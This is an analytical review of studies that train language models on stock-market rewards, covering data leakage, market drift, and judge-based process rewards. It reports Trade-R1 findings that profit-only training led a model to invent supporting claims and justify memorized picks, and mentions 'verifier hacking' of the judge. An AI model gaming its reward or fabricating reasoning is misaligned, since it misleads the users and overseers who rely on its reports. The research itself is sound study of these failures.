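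One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 rated the news as bad for Allergan when the company's name was visible and good when it was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but fell 15% when the deal failed six months later. GPT-3.5 may have used memorized information about the failure to judge a one-day trade.

This offers little reassurance about market rewards, because nobody had trained GPT-3.5 to profit from its memory. A reward based on one-day returns would penalize the Allergan answer and favour any memories that do help predict those returns, so training could remove the distraction without removing the leakage.

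*DatedGPT* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by testing models trained only on text from before each test date against versions also trained on later text. The average return of a portfolio based on DatedGPT's reading of news rose from 0.283% to 0.330% with later text, and its Sharpe ratio rose from 3.20 to 3.65. Another date-limited model, PIT-4B, improved from 0.296% to 0.327%, while a third, ChronoGPT, showed no such gain. In this task, leakage raised the returns of the two stronger models by a tenth to a sixth, even though they had not been trained to exploit it.

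Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported much larger effects in *Profit Mirage*. They ran five trading systems, all using GPT-4o, on NASDAQ-100 stocks in the second and third quarters of 2021 and again in the second half of 2024, after the model's training cutoff. The market gained about 13% to 14% in both periods, but in the later one the systems' returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

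Leakage probably explains part of this, but chance may too. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five systems share one language model and one set of stocks, so their results are far from independent. The designers may also have tuned the systems to earlier markets. Li and colleagues say the later returns collapsed to a "statistical zero", which overstates a fall of 50% to 72%.

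They also changed important inputs, such as earnings reports and price histories, and found that 69% to 82% of the systems' predictions stayed the same. They attribute this to memory, but a system that answers "buy" most of the time would produce the same result without having memorized anything.

Li and colleagues' last experiment is the closest to training on market outcomes. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on news and prices for the 30 Dow Jones companies from 2020 to 2022. On dates from the first half of 2022, within the training period, accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On unseen data, it fell by 22% and 18% of its starting value. If the models started near 50%, they ended near 40%, so they may have learned trends that later reversed as well as individual outcomes. Models might memorize less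 with reinforcement learning, but the experiment didn't test this.

### The dates in Trading-R1 and FinSMART

Trading-R1 was trained on data from months both before and after its backtest period of June to August 2024. Xiao and colleagues call the test fully out-of-sample because, during the test, the model saw only information available on each trading day. But the model could still have learned about the test period from the later training data. For example, an article from October 2024 may discuss the summer's results, and a 200-day average price from that month includes prices from the whole test period.

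Removing exactly three months also leaves test prices in the training labels. A label uses returns up to 15 trading days ahead, so labels for decisions from about 10 May 2024 onwards depend on prices in June. If the code used past returns instead, as the printed algorithm does, labels in early September depend on prices in August. The percentile thresholds cause a similar but smaller problem, because the label for a day in spring 2024 depends on how its score ranks against scores from 2025.

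The base model, Qwen3, came out on 29 April 2025, eight months after the test ended, so its pretraining data may also cover that summer. However, a Qwen model of the same size without further training lost money on five of the six assets in Xiao and colleagues' backtest. Any useful information it had memorized was not enough to prevent those losses without further training. Training a second copy only on January to May 2024, with a gap before June, would show how much the later months contributed, but would leave very little data.

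FinSMART's test period runs from 2019 to mid-2021, and its base model is Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. Llama 3's original training text very likely covers the whole test period, including which companies gained and lost in the pandemic. All of FinSMART's own training news predates the test period, but this split separates only the examples used for the market reward.

FinDPO, the version of Llama 3 trained on human labels, would share any memory FinSMART has of those years, but it earned much less. This could mean that leakage can't explain FinSMART's lead, or that the market reward taught the model to use its memory while human labels didn't. The one-day holding period favours the first explanation, since vague memories help little in predicting one-day returns. Iacovides and colleagues could settle the question by repeating the comparison with company names hidden or on news from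 after Llama 3's cutoff.

### AURA and the falling scores

Guo and colleagues avoided both problems in their test. AURA's sixteen-month gap kept test prices out of the training rewards. The first test decision came two days after the release of Qwen3, AURA's base model, so leakage through the base model can't have inflated the test results.

The rewards had no such protection, because the training tasks date from 2011 to 2023 and Qwen3 may have remembered many of their outcomes. The model improved on the later test, so it learned more than recall. But some of the reward may still have gone to recalling outcomes, which was no help on the test. Hiding company names during training would show how much.

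Guo and colleagues also ran the test on three general models without AURA's training. The models' scores fell by roughly 15 to 45 points from the first test period to the last, while a momentum rule's score stayed near 42. The first column below covers decisions from May 2025 to February 2026 and is calculated from the reported overall scores. The second covers March to June 2026.

| Forecaster | First two periods | Last period |
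|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 64.3 | 28.1 |
| Claude-Fable-5 | 53.8 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 48.9 | 38.6 |
| Momentum rule | 41.8 | 42.5 |
| AURA, 30 billion weights | 54.9 | 54.2 |

Leakage would produce this pattern. The three general models came out between June and August 2026, so their training text could include the outcomes of many decisions from 2025 but few from the last period. GLM-5.3, released last, fell the most. It was the only one of the three with published scores by horizon, and it did better on horizons of 21 days or more, where vague memory helps most, than on short ones.

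Guo and colleagues don't explain the decline, and it could have other causes. The last period might have been harder, but the momentum rule and AURA did about as well in it as before. The general models also forecast rises on about 70% of tasks, while the share of stocks that rose dropped from 55% to 49%. If their forecasts were otherwise unrelated to the outcome, this drop would lower their accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points. Chance would typically change accuracy between two periods by about five points, or more if the stocks moved together. It might therefore explain much of a 15-point fall, but not a 45-point fall.

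The declines could also have happened because the models' legitimate background knowledge became outdated, which is harder to rule out. A model that knows a company's products and rivals can interpret its news better, and that knowledge ages. AURA's score held steady even though its base model was older still, but its training may have taught it to rely more on the evidence it retrieved. Leakage is the most likely main cause of GLM-5.3's decline. The evidence for leakage is much weaker for GPT-5.6, whose decline was the smallest.

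### Hiding names and dates

Telling a model to ignore information from after a given date is the easiest remedy, but it works poorly. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o not to use information from after 2010 when estimating US economic growth. When the instruction was only in the system prompt, the model correctly judged whether growth exceeded 2.5% in 98% of later quarters, the same as in earlier ones. When the instruction was repeated in the question, the model refused to answer for most of the later quarters.

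Hiding names and dates works better for short texts than long ones. GPT-4o identified Apple in all 74 cases from the opening statements of earnings calls, even with names, numbers, places and dates removed. It identified 66% of large companies and 31% of small ones. It was right only 7.5% of the time when given single masked headlines about the largest tenth of companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare this with 1.4% for random guessing, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%, so masking hid these companies almost completely. Trading-R1's inputs contain at least 20,000 tokens of news, accounts and prices, so hiding the company in them would be much harder.

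Masking can protect training as well as testing, because a developer can apply it to every training example. But training rewards the model for working out which company a masked text describes. A mask that hides the company from the base model may stop working after thousands of updates, so the developer would have to repeat the identification test during training. Masking also keeps the model from using legitimate knowledge, such as what the company sells and who its competitors are.

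### Models with an early cutoff

Training a model only on text up to a certain date keeps it from recalling later returns, both when they are used as rewards and when they are used as tests. DatedGPT trained a separate model from scratch for each cutoff year, on about 100 billion tokens each. Training with market rewards would require only one of these models. A model whose text ends in 2013 could learn from returns in 2014, then 2015, and so on, as long as training moves through the years in order and never goes back.

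A model trained this way is weaker, because 100 billion tokens is very little by current standards and less text exists from before 2014. It would also lack information about companies and technologies that appeared later, unless its inputs explained them. Developers would have to find out whether clean rewards make up for the weaker starting point.

*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) proposes a correction that takes less compute and doesn't change the model's weights. One prompt draws out as much of the model's memory as possible, and the method subtracts the resulting predictions from the model's normal ones as it generates text. This can make a backtest more reliable, but it doesn't by itself stop a leaked reward from strengthening recall during training.

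A developer can check for leakage during training. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) estimates how likely it is that a prompt appeared in the model's training text, then checks whether forecasts are more accurate on prompts the model is more likely to have seen. If that correlation grew stronger as training went on, the reward would probably be reinforcing recall of past outcomes. The check can miss cases where the model never read the prompt itself but read about the outcome elsewhere.

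### Waiting for new data

Testing only on dates after the cutoff avoids leakage through the base model, but it leaves few outcomes. If a model is right 55% of the time before its cutoff and 52% after, the three-point gap reaches two standard errors only with about 1,100 independent outcomes after the cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object to using a small later sample to check a large earlier one because the check would usually miss a leak of this size.

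The most reliable test is to fix the model and its trading rule, then evaluate them on later market data. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) preregistered such a forward test on news published after its models' release, because all of the models came out after its historical sample ended. A forward test only keeps outcomes the model already knows out of the evaluation. Keeping them out of training requires that the rewards also come from dates after the model's knowledge cutoff.

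Using only months the model can't have read about worsens the noise problem. There were about 35 separate ten-day periods from Qwen3's release to the end of September 2026. If a developer trained on half of them, using 500 stocks whose excess returns have a correlation of 0.01, the data would amount to roughly 1,500 independent outcomes. That is enough to detect an information coefficient of 0.06, but detecting one of 0.03 takes 4,400 outcomes. By the same calculation, the years 2011 to 2023 contain about 27,000 outcomes, but a current model may remember many of them. Switching to a newer base model makes the shortage worse, because its later cutoff means it may have read about some of the months that were clean for the older model.

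## Markets that change after training

Even if a model can't have read about an outcome, the market may have changed since. Suppose a stock used to gain an average of 0.5% in the ten days after its company reported record orders. By the time a developer has trained a model to buy on such news, other traders may react within seconds, leaving no gain on average.

A market is non-stationary if the same input and action have a different expected reward at a later date. If $Q_t(x,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ on input $x$ at date $t$, this means that for some later date $t'$,

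$$Q_{t'}(x,a) \neq Q_t(x,a).$$

Whether an action's expected reward changes after training depends partly on what the model's input contains. If buying on good news works only when interest rates are falling, the expected reward for buying changes over time for a model that receives only the news. If the input also includes interest rates, good news when rates are falling is a different input from good news when they are not, and the expected reward for buying in each case may stay the same.

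Collecting more trades from the same period averages out noise but doesn't correct for non-stationarity. More trades from 2015, for example, only give a more exact estimate of what worked in 2015. Non-stationarity and leakage can both make a model do worse on later dates, but leakage does so by inflating the earlier scores, while a market change lowers the later ones. Scoring a simple price rule such as momentum helps to tell them apart, because a market change can lower the rule's score but a language model's memory can't affect it.

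### Sudden changes, drift and decay

A financial crisis can change expected rewards within days, but a trader may take years to notice. Suppose a policy's average daily gain drops overnight from 0.05% to −0.05%, with a standard deviation of 2%. If the policy makes one trade a day, the drop equals two standard errors of the average gain only after 1,600 trading days, or more than six years. If it trades 100 stocks a day, with a correlation of 0.01 between their excess returns, reaching the same threshold takes about 32 days.

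Other changes are gradual. If the pump maker slowly moves from selling pumps to leasing them, record orders become a worse predictor of next year's profit.

Traders can also weaken a signal by using it. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 stock characteristics that published research had linked to later returns. For most characteristics, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks with the highest expected returns and shorting the fifth with the lowest. The average return was 0.58% a month during the period each original study covered, 0.40% between the end of that period and publication, and 0.26% after publication. Using a regression that allows for differences between the characteristics, they estimated that returns were 26% lower than in the original period before publication and 58% lower after it.

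McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 26 percentage points of the decline to statistical bias in the original studies, such as researchers reporting patterns that arose by chance, and at least the other 32 points to investors who learned about the signal from the publication. Their evidence for the investors' role is that trading volume in the affected stocks rose after publication and that returns fell less where the stocks were costly to trade. A model rewarded on data from the original years would learn from the full 0.58%, although less than half of it remained after publication.

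Language models may be causing the same kind of decay. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (first posted in 2023 and later extended), Lopez-Lira and Tang had GPT-4 rate headlines about 4,123 US stocks. Their data start in October 2021, just after the model's training cutoff. A simulated portfolio that bought stocks with good news and shorted those with bad news had an annualized Sharpe ratio of 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024.

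This downward trend is about two standard errors from zero by Lo's formula for the standard error of a Sharpe ratio, so it probably isn't just chance. Lopez-Lira and Tang link it to the spread of language models among investors, but they call the evidence suggestive. More than half of the fall came between late 2021 and 2022. ChatGPT's popularity can't explain that part because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, although some professional traders already used earlier language models.

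If many developers train the same open models on the same price history, their models may learn to make the same trades. *Alpha-R1* warns that systems relying on similar signals could amplify correlated trading. An ordinary backtest can't reveal this problem, because its prices come from a time before anyone used the model.

### How much history to train on

A developer can train only on recent data, but having fewer outcomes makes the estimate of the average gain noisier. With one trade a day and a daily volatility of 2%, a year of outcomes gives a standard error of 0.13 percentage points for the average daily gain, well above a typical edge of 0.05 points. Ten years of outcomes reduce the standard error to 0.04 points, but the average then includes years in which the edge was different.

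Suppose the edge shrinks by $d$ percentage points a year. The average over the last $T$ years matches the edge in the middle of that period, so it overstates today's edge by $dT/2$. Combining this with the noise gives a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{250\,T} + \left(\frac{dT}{2}\right)^2}.$$

The table uses $d = 0.01$, so an edge of 0.05% today was 0.15% ten years ago. All errors are in percentage points.

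| Years of data | Error from noise | Error from drift | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 0.005 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.015 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.059 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.064 |

The best window is about seven years, and even then the typical error is larger than the edge. Trading more stocks reduces the noise without requiring older data. If 100 stocks a day count as 50 independent trades, the best window is just under two years and the typical error falls to 0.016. Any window leaves some error from both noise and drift, because shortening it to reduce drift adds noise.

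After a sudden change, the best window starts on the day of the change. If an edge of 0.05% turned into −0.05% five years ago, a ten-year window gives an average of zero, while a five-year window gives the correct −0.05% on average. But the developer would have to know when the change happened, and detecting it from profits alone could take six years at one trade a day.

Lopez-Lira and Tang also trained conventional forecasting models on actual returns, using rolling six-month windows. The best result with OpenAI's text embeddings was a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 on overnight news, with about 106,000 observations. On news from the trading day, with only about 26,000, the ratio was 1.71. GPT-4, which they had not trained on returns, reached 2.63 on the same daytime news. Short windows may leave too little data for training, but the 0.9 gap between GPT-4 and the trained models covers less than three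 years and could also be chance.

### Retraining FinSMART

Retraining can add new data without discarding the old. Iacovides and colleagues tested this with FinSMART, their news sentiment model. They trained a static version only on articles published through 2018. They retrained another version every six months from mid-2019 on all the articles available at that point, and used each new model for the following six months.

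| Version | Cumulative return | Sharpe ratio | RankIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 264.9% | 1.97 | 0.061 |
| Retrained | 406.2% | 2.41 | 0.065 |

Retraining raised cumulative return by 53% but raised RankIC, which measures how well the model ranks stocks, by only 7%. The two versions are identical for the first half of 2019, so the whole difference comes from four retrained models over the next two years, which include the pandemic crash and recovery. Recent data may have been unusually useful then, and a single market history can't show whether retraining would help as much in calmer years.

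The comparison also can't separate the benefit of newer data from that of more data. The static model was trained on about 30,000 articles, while the test period contained about 325,000, so the later models probably learned from several times as many. Iacovides and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the number of articles added in a half-year and the gain from retraining, which more data or newer data could explain equally well. With only four half-years, two unrelated series would have a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, 28% of the time. Retraining on only the latest 30,000 articles would show how much newer data helps by itself.

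Retraining could also have strengthened recall, because rewards based on 2020 returns may have trained the later models to use what Llama 3 had learned about the pandemic in pretraining.

### A fixed scoring model in Alpha-R1

*Alpha-R1* takes a different approach by describing current market conditions in the model's input and keeping part of the scoring rule fixed. Each day, the model receives a summary of recent prices and news, along with written profiles of 40 candidate factors. It chooses up to ten factors that suit the conditions. The fixed linear model then predicts each stock's return:

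$$R_{\text{pred}} = \beta_0 + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i V_i.$$

Here $A$ is the set of chosen factors, $V_i$ is the stock's value for factor $i$ on the previous day, and $\beta_i$ is a coefficient estimated from data for 2020 to 2023. A simulated portfolio buys the ten stocks with the highest predictions and holds them for five days. The reward is the portfolio's excess return after costs, with deductions for invalid or incoherent answers.

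With fixed coefficients, a given choice of factors on a given date gets the same reward throughout training. The market can still change, so factors that beat the index in 2024 may trail it in 2025.

The fixed coefficients also limit how far the model can adapt. Suppose that from 2020 to 2023, stocks that fell 5% in a week typically gained 1% in the next. The coefficient for that factor would then favour recent losers. If such stocks later tend to keep falling, the coefficient's sign should be reversed, but the model can only leave the factor out. That may cause errors too, because if the developers estimated all the coefficients together, each one depends on the other factors being present. Predictions from a few factors could therefore be poor even in an unchanged market.

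The developers trained the model on data from 2024 and tested it on data from 2025. The table gives annualized returns, with Sharpe ratios in brackets. The last two rows cover indices of smaller companies that the developers didn't use in training.

| Index | Buy and hold | Untrained model | Alpha-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 19.3% (0.80) | 12.9% (0.47) | 47.9% (1.62) |
| CSI 300 | 22.2% (1.31) | 15.4% (0.79) | 40.6% (2.23) |
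| Russell 2000 | 13.8% (0.48) | −9.4% (−0.43) | 80.5% (2.46) |
| CSI 1000 | 32.5% (1.33) | 14.5% (0.61) | 73.5% (2.80) |

These gains are large but cover only one year. With a cautious count of 101 to 158 attempts, the deflated Sharpe ratio was between 0.39 and 0.85, which *Alpha-R1* acknowledges is below the usual standard of 0.95.

Its estimates of alpha are also doubtful because the portfolios' betas in the same regressions are only 0.12 to 0.24, which is very low for portfolios that hold ten stocks, no short positions and usually little cash. The portfolio and index returns may have covered different hours of trading, which would make beta look too low and alpha too high.

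The year 2025 wasn't a hard test of the fixed coefficients either, because the candidate factors kept 79% to 91% of their 2021 RankIC. The market description does seem to matter, since versions trained without its price information earned 19 percentage points less on the S&P 500 and versions without news earned 13 points less. But there is little sign that the model learned to recognize regimes. Its choice of factors changed from day to day but didn't cluster by market volatility.

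### RETuning after six months

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *RETuning* that their method still works after six months and on unseen stocks. Their models receive up to 32,000 tokens about a Chinese stock and predict whether it will open more than 3% above the previous day's close, more than 3% below it, or in between. Training used data from January to November 2024. It began with demonstrations of how to collect and weigh evidence, followed by GRPO with rewards for correctness, format and consistency.

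The researchers measured F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing scores about 0.333. In December 2024, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.348 before training, 0.372 after the demonstrations and 0.420 after GRPO. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.357, 0.364 and 0.407 at the same stages. The best score, 0.420, is only about an eighth of the way from random guessing to perfect prediction.

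The six-month result comes from June 2025, when taking the majority of several answers still improved the trained models' predictions. Lin and colleagues chart the June scores but don't state the size of the models' advantage, so it is hard to judge how much of the December gain remained.

In the December results, the larger model, with 32 answers per question, scored about 0.45 on unseen stocks, 0.42 on unseen dates, and 0.50 when both were unseen. The last group should be the hardest, so its high score may be luck. It covers 50 stocks in one month, or roughly 170 cases if the examples were spread evenly, and a score based on so few cases would typically vary by about 0.04 by chance.

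Lin and colleagues also balanced the three classes, although overnight moves of more than 3% are uncommon. Suppose that 2% of stocks rise that much overnight and another 2% fall that much. If a model gets 42% of each class right and splits its errors evenly, only about 3% of its "up" predictions will be correct. The researchers didn't test whether trading on the predictions would make money.

### Prompted strategies over twenty years

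*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested two prompted trading systems, FinMem and FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. Their developers had reported good results over six months on five or six stocks. Neither system's language model was trained on market returns, so the test mainly shows that short evaluations can be misleading.

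Li and colleagues first repeated FinMem's original test. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla, but the new runs gained 20% with one version of GPT-4o and 5% with another. For a longer test, they used fixed rules to select stocks from historical S&P 500 lists, including companies that later left the market. With randomly selected stocks, the average Sharpe ratio was 0.32 for buying and holding, 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. The language models may have memorized some data from this period, which should have improved their results.

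The test also included numerical traders trained on past returns with reinforcement learning, which makes them closer to models with a market reward. Their Sharpe ratios on the same stocks were between 0.09 and 0.18, also below the ratio for buying and holding.

To compare regimes, Li and colleagues labelled a calendar year as rising if the S&P 500 gained at least 20% and falling if it lost at least 20%. The table gives average Sharpe ratios.

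| Strategy | Rising years | Falling years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

They conclude that the language-model systems are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The first conclusion has better support because the period includes several strong years. The second appears to be based on only one falling year, 2008, because the index's loss in 2022 was slightly less than the 20% their definition requires. FinAgent also did only a little worse than buying and holding in falling markets.

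Training on market returns could correct the model's caution without teaching it to handle a falling market. In a year when the market gains 20%, an average stock rises about 0.08% a day, more than a typical edge of 0.05%. A reward based on raw returns therefore favours buying everything over careful analysis. A model trained this way would do better in the next rising market, but it might lose more in a crash.

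Several language models trained on market outcomes learned from periods like this. Trading-R1 and AlphaQuanter were each trained on less than two years of data, and Alpha-R1 on 2024 alone. Alpha-R1's reward uses excess returns, but in a rising year these still favour high-beta stocks, which tend to lose the most in a crash.

Training on more years of data helps less than one might expect from the number of trading days, because major downturns are rare. A twenty-year training set that includes 2008 contains about 5,000 trading days but only one year like 2008. A model might learn from that year how to trade in a banking crisis and then face a pandemic or a sharp rise in interest rates. To learn a general rule for when to reduce risk, it would need examples from many separate downturns.

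Li and colleagues recommend explicit controls that reduce exposure as volatility or losses rise. A developer can apply such limits outside the language model, so they work even if its training data never included a crash.

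## Whether profit rewards improve the reasoning

A market reward depends only on the final decision, so a model can earn it with reasoning that has little to do with the news in its input. If better analysis leads to better trades, training on profit should still improve the analysis. But the model may learn which shares tend to do well while its written analysis gets worse.

### A higher return with worse reasoning

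In Trade-R1, Sun and colleagues found that the analysis got much worse. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on summaries of Chinese financial news, market data and interviews with executives, averaging nearly 30,000 tokens. Each day's input came in 15 versions, each with a different investment style, such as looking for high dividends or following merger rumours. The model recommended shares, and its reward was the portfolio's ten-day excess return after costs. Sun and colleagues trained it on data from July 2024 to June 2025, tested it on the next four months and averaged the results over five random seeds.

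A second language model, Doubao-seed-1.8, judged how well the evidence, reasoning and decision agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on the market reward alone raised the test return from 32.6% to 37.6%, but the judge's score fell from 0.90 to 0.44. The hallucination rate, a measure of invented claims, rose from 1.9% to 22.5%.

Sun and colleagues think that the model memorized shares that had done well in training and made up reasons for buying them. This fits the smaller drop in the score on US shares, from 0.77 to 0.66, perhaps because those shares were not in the training data and the model had not memorized any to recommend. But the reasoning could also have deteriorated without memorization, because GRPO makes every token of a profitable rollout more likely, including invented claims. Counting how often the model recommended the same shares regardless of the news would help distinguish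 the two explanations.

Qwen3 may have had some favourites before it was trained on the market reward, because its original training text may cover much of the period that supplied the rewards, though not the test period.

### Checking the reasoning against the evidence

A process reward is based on the quality of the reasoning rather than the outcome. To compute theirs, Sun and colleagues first retrieve the evidence for each recommended share. A program finds every mention of the share in the input, and a model picks the passages closest in meaning to the answer. This cuts what the judge reads from about 30,000 tokens to 10,000 and halves the evaluation time.

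The judge then gives three scores:

- Factuality: do the retrieved passages support the reasoning?
- Deduction: does the decision follow from the reasoning?
- Consistency: does the decision fit the retrieved passages?

The average of these scores is $s$, which changes the market reward $r$ as follows:

$$G(r,s) = \begin{cases} r\,(0.5+s) & \text{if } r>0,\\ r\,(2-s) & \text{if } r\le 0.\end{cases}$$

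Sun and colleagues also tested a simpler version that adds the two parts, $r + 2s$.

In the pump maker example, one rollout cited growing orders and another relied on a contract won by a different company with the same name. Suppose the judge scores them 0.9 and 0.3. The table shows their rewards if the share beats the index by 1%, and if it trails the index by 7% because of a fire.

| Reward formula | Careful, +1% | Mistaken, +1% | Careful, −7% | Mistaken, −7% |
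|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market only | 1.0 | 1.0 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| Multiply by $s$ | 0.9 | 0.3 | −6.3 | −2.1 |
| Add $2s$ | 2.8 | 1.6 | −5.2 | −6.4 |
| Separate multipliers | 1.4 | 0.8 | −7.7 | −11.9 |

The last two formulas give the careful analysis a higher reward in both cases, but only if the judge detects the mistake. The judge might miss it because a search for the company's name would also retrieve the article about its namesake, which would appear to support the mistaken reasoning.

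### Why multiplying by the score fails

Multiplying every return by $s$ favors poor reasoning when the return is negative, because a lower score shrinks the loss. In the table, the mistaken rollout loses 2.1, while the careful one loses 6.3.

The model writes its reasoning before the outcome is known, but it can still learn to write worse reasoning in situations that often lead to losses. Multiplying the return by $s$ also rewards good reasoning only weakly on average. If excess returns average 0.5% with a standard deviation of 5%, raising $s$ from 0 to 1 adds only 0.5 to the average reward. With separate multipliers, it adds the average absolute return, about 4, because better reasoning raises the reward after both gains and losses.

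When Sun and colleagues trained a model with the simple multiplication, its judge score was 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. Confusing news might explain some of this gap, since it could lead to both weak reasoning and losses. But the model trained with separate multipliers scored 0.966 on its losing trades, which supports Sun and colleagues' explanation.

### Does the formula reduce noise?

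Sun and colleagues argue that separate multipliers also make the market reward less noisy. They treat a return as the sum of random noise and a part that the reasoning justifies. If a trade makes money by luck, they expect the judge to score its reasoning near 0. The formula then halves the reward, which reduces its variance by 75%.

Many lucky trades are well reasoned, contrary to the argument's assumption. A careful analyst who buys the pump maker may profit from a takeover bid that nobody could have foreseen. The judge compares the text with the evidence, so it would give that trade a high score. The formula would then multiply the lucky gain by nearly 1.5 and more than double its variance.

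The calculation also covers only gains. After a loss, a score of 0 from the judge doubles the reward's size and quadruples its variance. The average squared reward for a poorly argued trade, taken over gains and losses of equal size, is about twice what it would be without the judge.

Separate multipliers also change which trades are worth making. If gains and losses are the same size, a trade has a positive average reward when its chance of winning exceeds

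$$\frac{2-s}{2.5}.$$

For a score of 0.97 this is 41%, so a well-argued trade can lose money on average and still receive a positive reward. The reward for a well-argued bet with even odds grows with the stake, which encourages volatility. GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens this incentive but does not remove it when the rollouts choose different volatile stocks.

If all eight rollouts choose the same portfolio, the market return has no effect on the update. Every rollout has the same return, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the differences in $s$. The update then trains the model to write analysis that the judge prefers, whether or not the shares were a good choice.

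### Results in China and the United States

Sun and colleagues trained every version on Chinese shares and tested it in both markets. The table gives cumulative returns, with Sharpe ratios in brackets, and the judge's scores.

| Version | China: return | China: judge | US: return | US: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 17.9% (3.31) | – | 10.4% (2.42) | – |
| Untrained | 32.6% (2.79) | 0.90 | 16.9% (2.18) | 0.77 |
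| Market reward only | 37.6% (3.03) | 0.44 | 12.6% (1.71) | 0.66 |
| Add $2s$ | 39.4% (3.07) | 0.96 | 11.4% (1.47) | 0.76 |
| Separate multipliers | 37.8% (3.04) | 0.97 | 15.3% (1.95) | 0.78 |

In China, every model had a lower Sharpe ratio than the index, including three general models that Sun and colleagues tested without training. Separate multipliers more than doubled the judge's score compared with the market reward alone, but the return and Sharpe ratio stayed almost the same. The model may have bought much the same shares in both cases and only learned to justify its choices better. Comparing the two sets of portfolios would test this.

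In the United States, all three trained versions earned less than the untrained model. Sun and colleagues emphasize that the version trained with separate multipliers did better than the other two, and they take this as a sign that the reasoning transfers between markets. It beat the version trained on the market reward alone by 2.7 percentage points, but the standard deviation between seeds was 4.3 points for the former and 1.2 points for the latter. With five seeds each, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, without accounting for market luck.

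The improvement in reasoning didn't carry over to US shares either. With separate multipliers, the judge's score was 0.777, compared with 0.774 for the untrained model, and the hallucination rate was slightly higher (8.0% against 6.9%). The process reward did, however, prevent most of the damage done by training on profit.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that four months is too short to show how the method would perform over a full market cycle. They used one model size and only text inputs, and they stopped training at a preset step, before it had fully converged. They say longer training might teach the model to fool the judge, which they call "verifier hacking".

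### What the judge's score measures

The model was trained on the same kind of judge score that was then the main test of its reasoning, so a high score after training shows that it learned to score well with that kind of judge. The evidence for better reasoning would be stronger if a different judge or human analysts also found that the reasoning had improved.

One comparison suggests the type of judge matters a great deal. Sun and colleagues trained another version of the model with a judge that read the whole input instead of retrieved passages. This version did worse than the untrained model on both measures, with a final score of 0.81 against 0.90 and a lower return of 26.5%. If the retrieval-based judge gave that score, training with one judge lowered the model's score from the other.

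The judge's scores for the general models are also odd. It gave the untrained 8-billion-weight model 0.90 on Chinese shares, but gave the much larger Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 only 0.54 and 0.58. Larger models may draw more on background knowledge, and a judge given only the retrieved passages could mark that knowledge as unsupported even when it is correct.

An analysis can also agree with the evidence without justifying the trade. In one printed example, the task was to find distressed companies with new management. The model repeatedly noted that the news mentioned no new management at the companies it considered. It still leaned towards buying companies that had beaten earnings forecasts, because this might be a sign of restructuring. The earnings figures were accurate, so checking them against the news wouldn't have exposed the problem.

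Even a flawless analysis of public news may be worthless to a trader if the share price already reflects the news. The judge cannot check this from the text. With separate multipliers, the average score was 0.966 on losing trades and 0.974 overall, so the scores barely distinguished good trades from bad ones.

### The judge in Alpha-R1

*Alpha-R1*, which has several of the same authors, uses a more cautious formula. Claude 3.5 Haiku looks for contradictions, confused language, invented content, repetition and other irrational reasoning. It gives a penalty from 0 to 10, which the formula divides by 10 to get $P$:

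$$r_{\text{adjusted}} = r - |r|\,P.$$

Like Trade-R1, this method makes gains smaller and losses larger when the reasoning is poor. When the reasoning is perfect, Trade-R1 multiplies gains by 1.5, but this method leaves the market reward unchanged, so a well-argued bet with even odds has an average reward of zero.

*Alpha-R1* describes the judge as a check on consistency, not proof that the written reasoning caused the decision or that the chosen factors will be profitable. Three finance reviewers mostly agreed with the direction of the judge's ratings. The study doesn't include a version trained without the judge, so the judge's contribution to the high returns in 2025 is unknown.

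Two other tests in the study are more informative about reasoning because they examine what the decisions depend on. A simple program that matched keywords between the market description and the factor profiles earned 25 to 57 percentage points less than the trained model. The researchers also rewrote the profiles without words that directly named market conditions, while keeping the explanation of how each factor works. The model kept 71% to 90% of its performance, which suggests it was using more than those keywords. Both tests cover a single year, so market luck affects them too.

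### Rubrics for forecasting agents

Process rewards can also replace outcome rewards entirely. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to forecast world events without rewarding correct forecasts.

The model searches the web and periodically condenses what it has found into a summary of its current probability, the evidence, its past searches and what to look up next, then clears the rest of its working text. Each summary ends a segment, which a judge, GLM-5.2, scores without seeing the outcome. The rubric covers the choice of searches, the treatment of evidence, the inferences, the probability and the accuracy of the summary. Each area has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and the reward is the total divided by the maximum. A serious violation, such as inventing a fact or using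 the leaked outcome, gives a reward of −1 regardless of the other scores.

The table gives average squared errors on questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and Polymarket. Lower is better.

| Version | ForecastBench (229) | Polymarket (126) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
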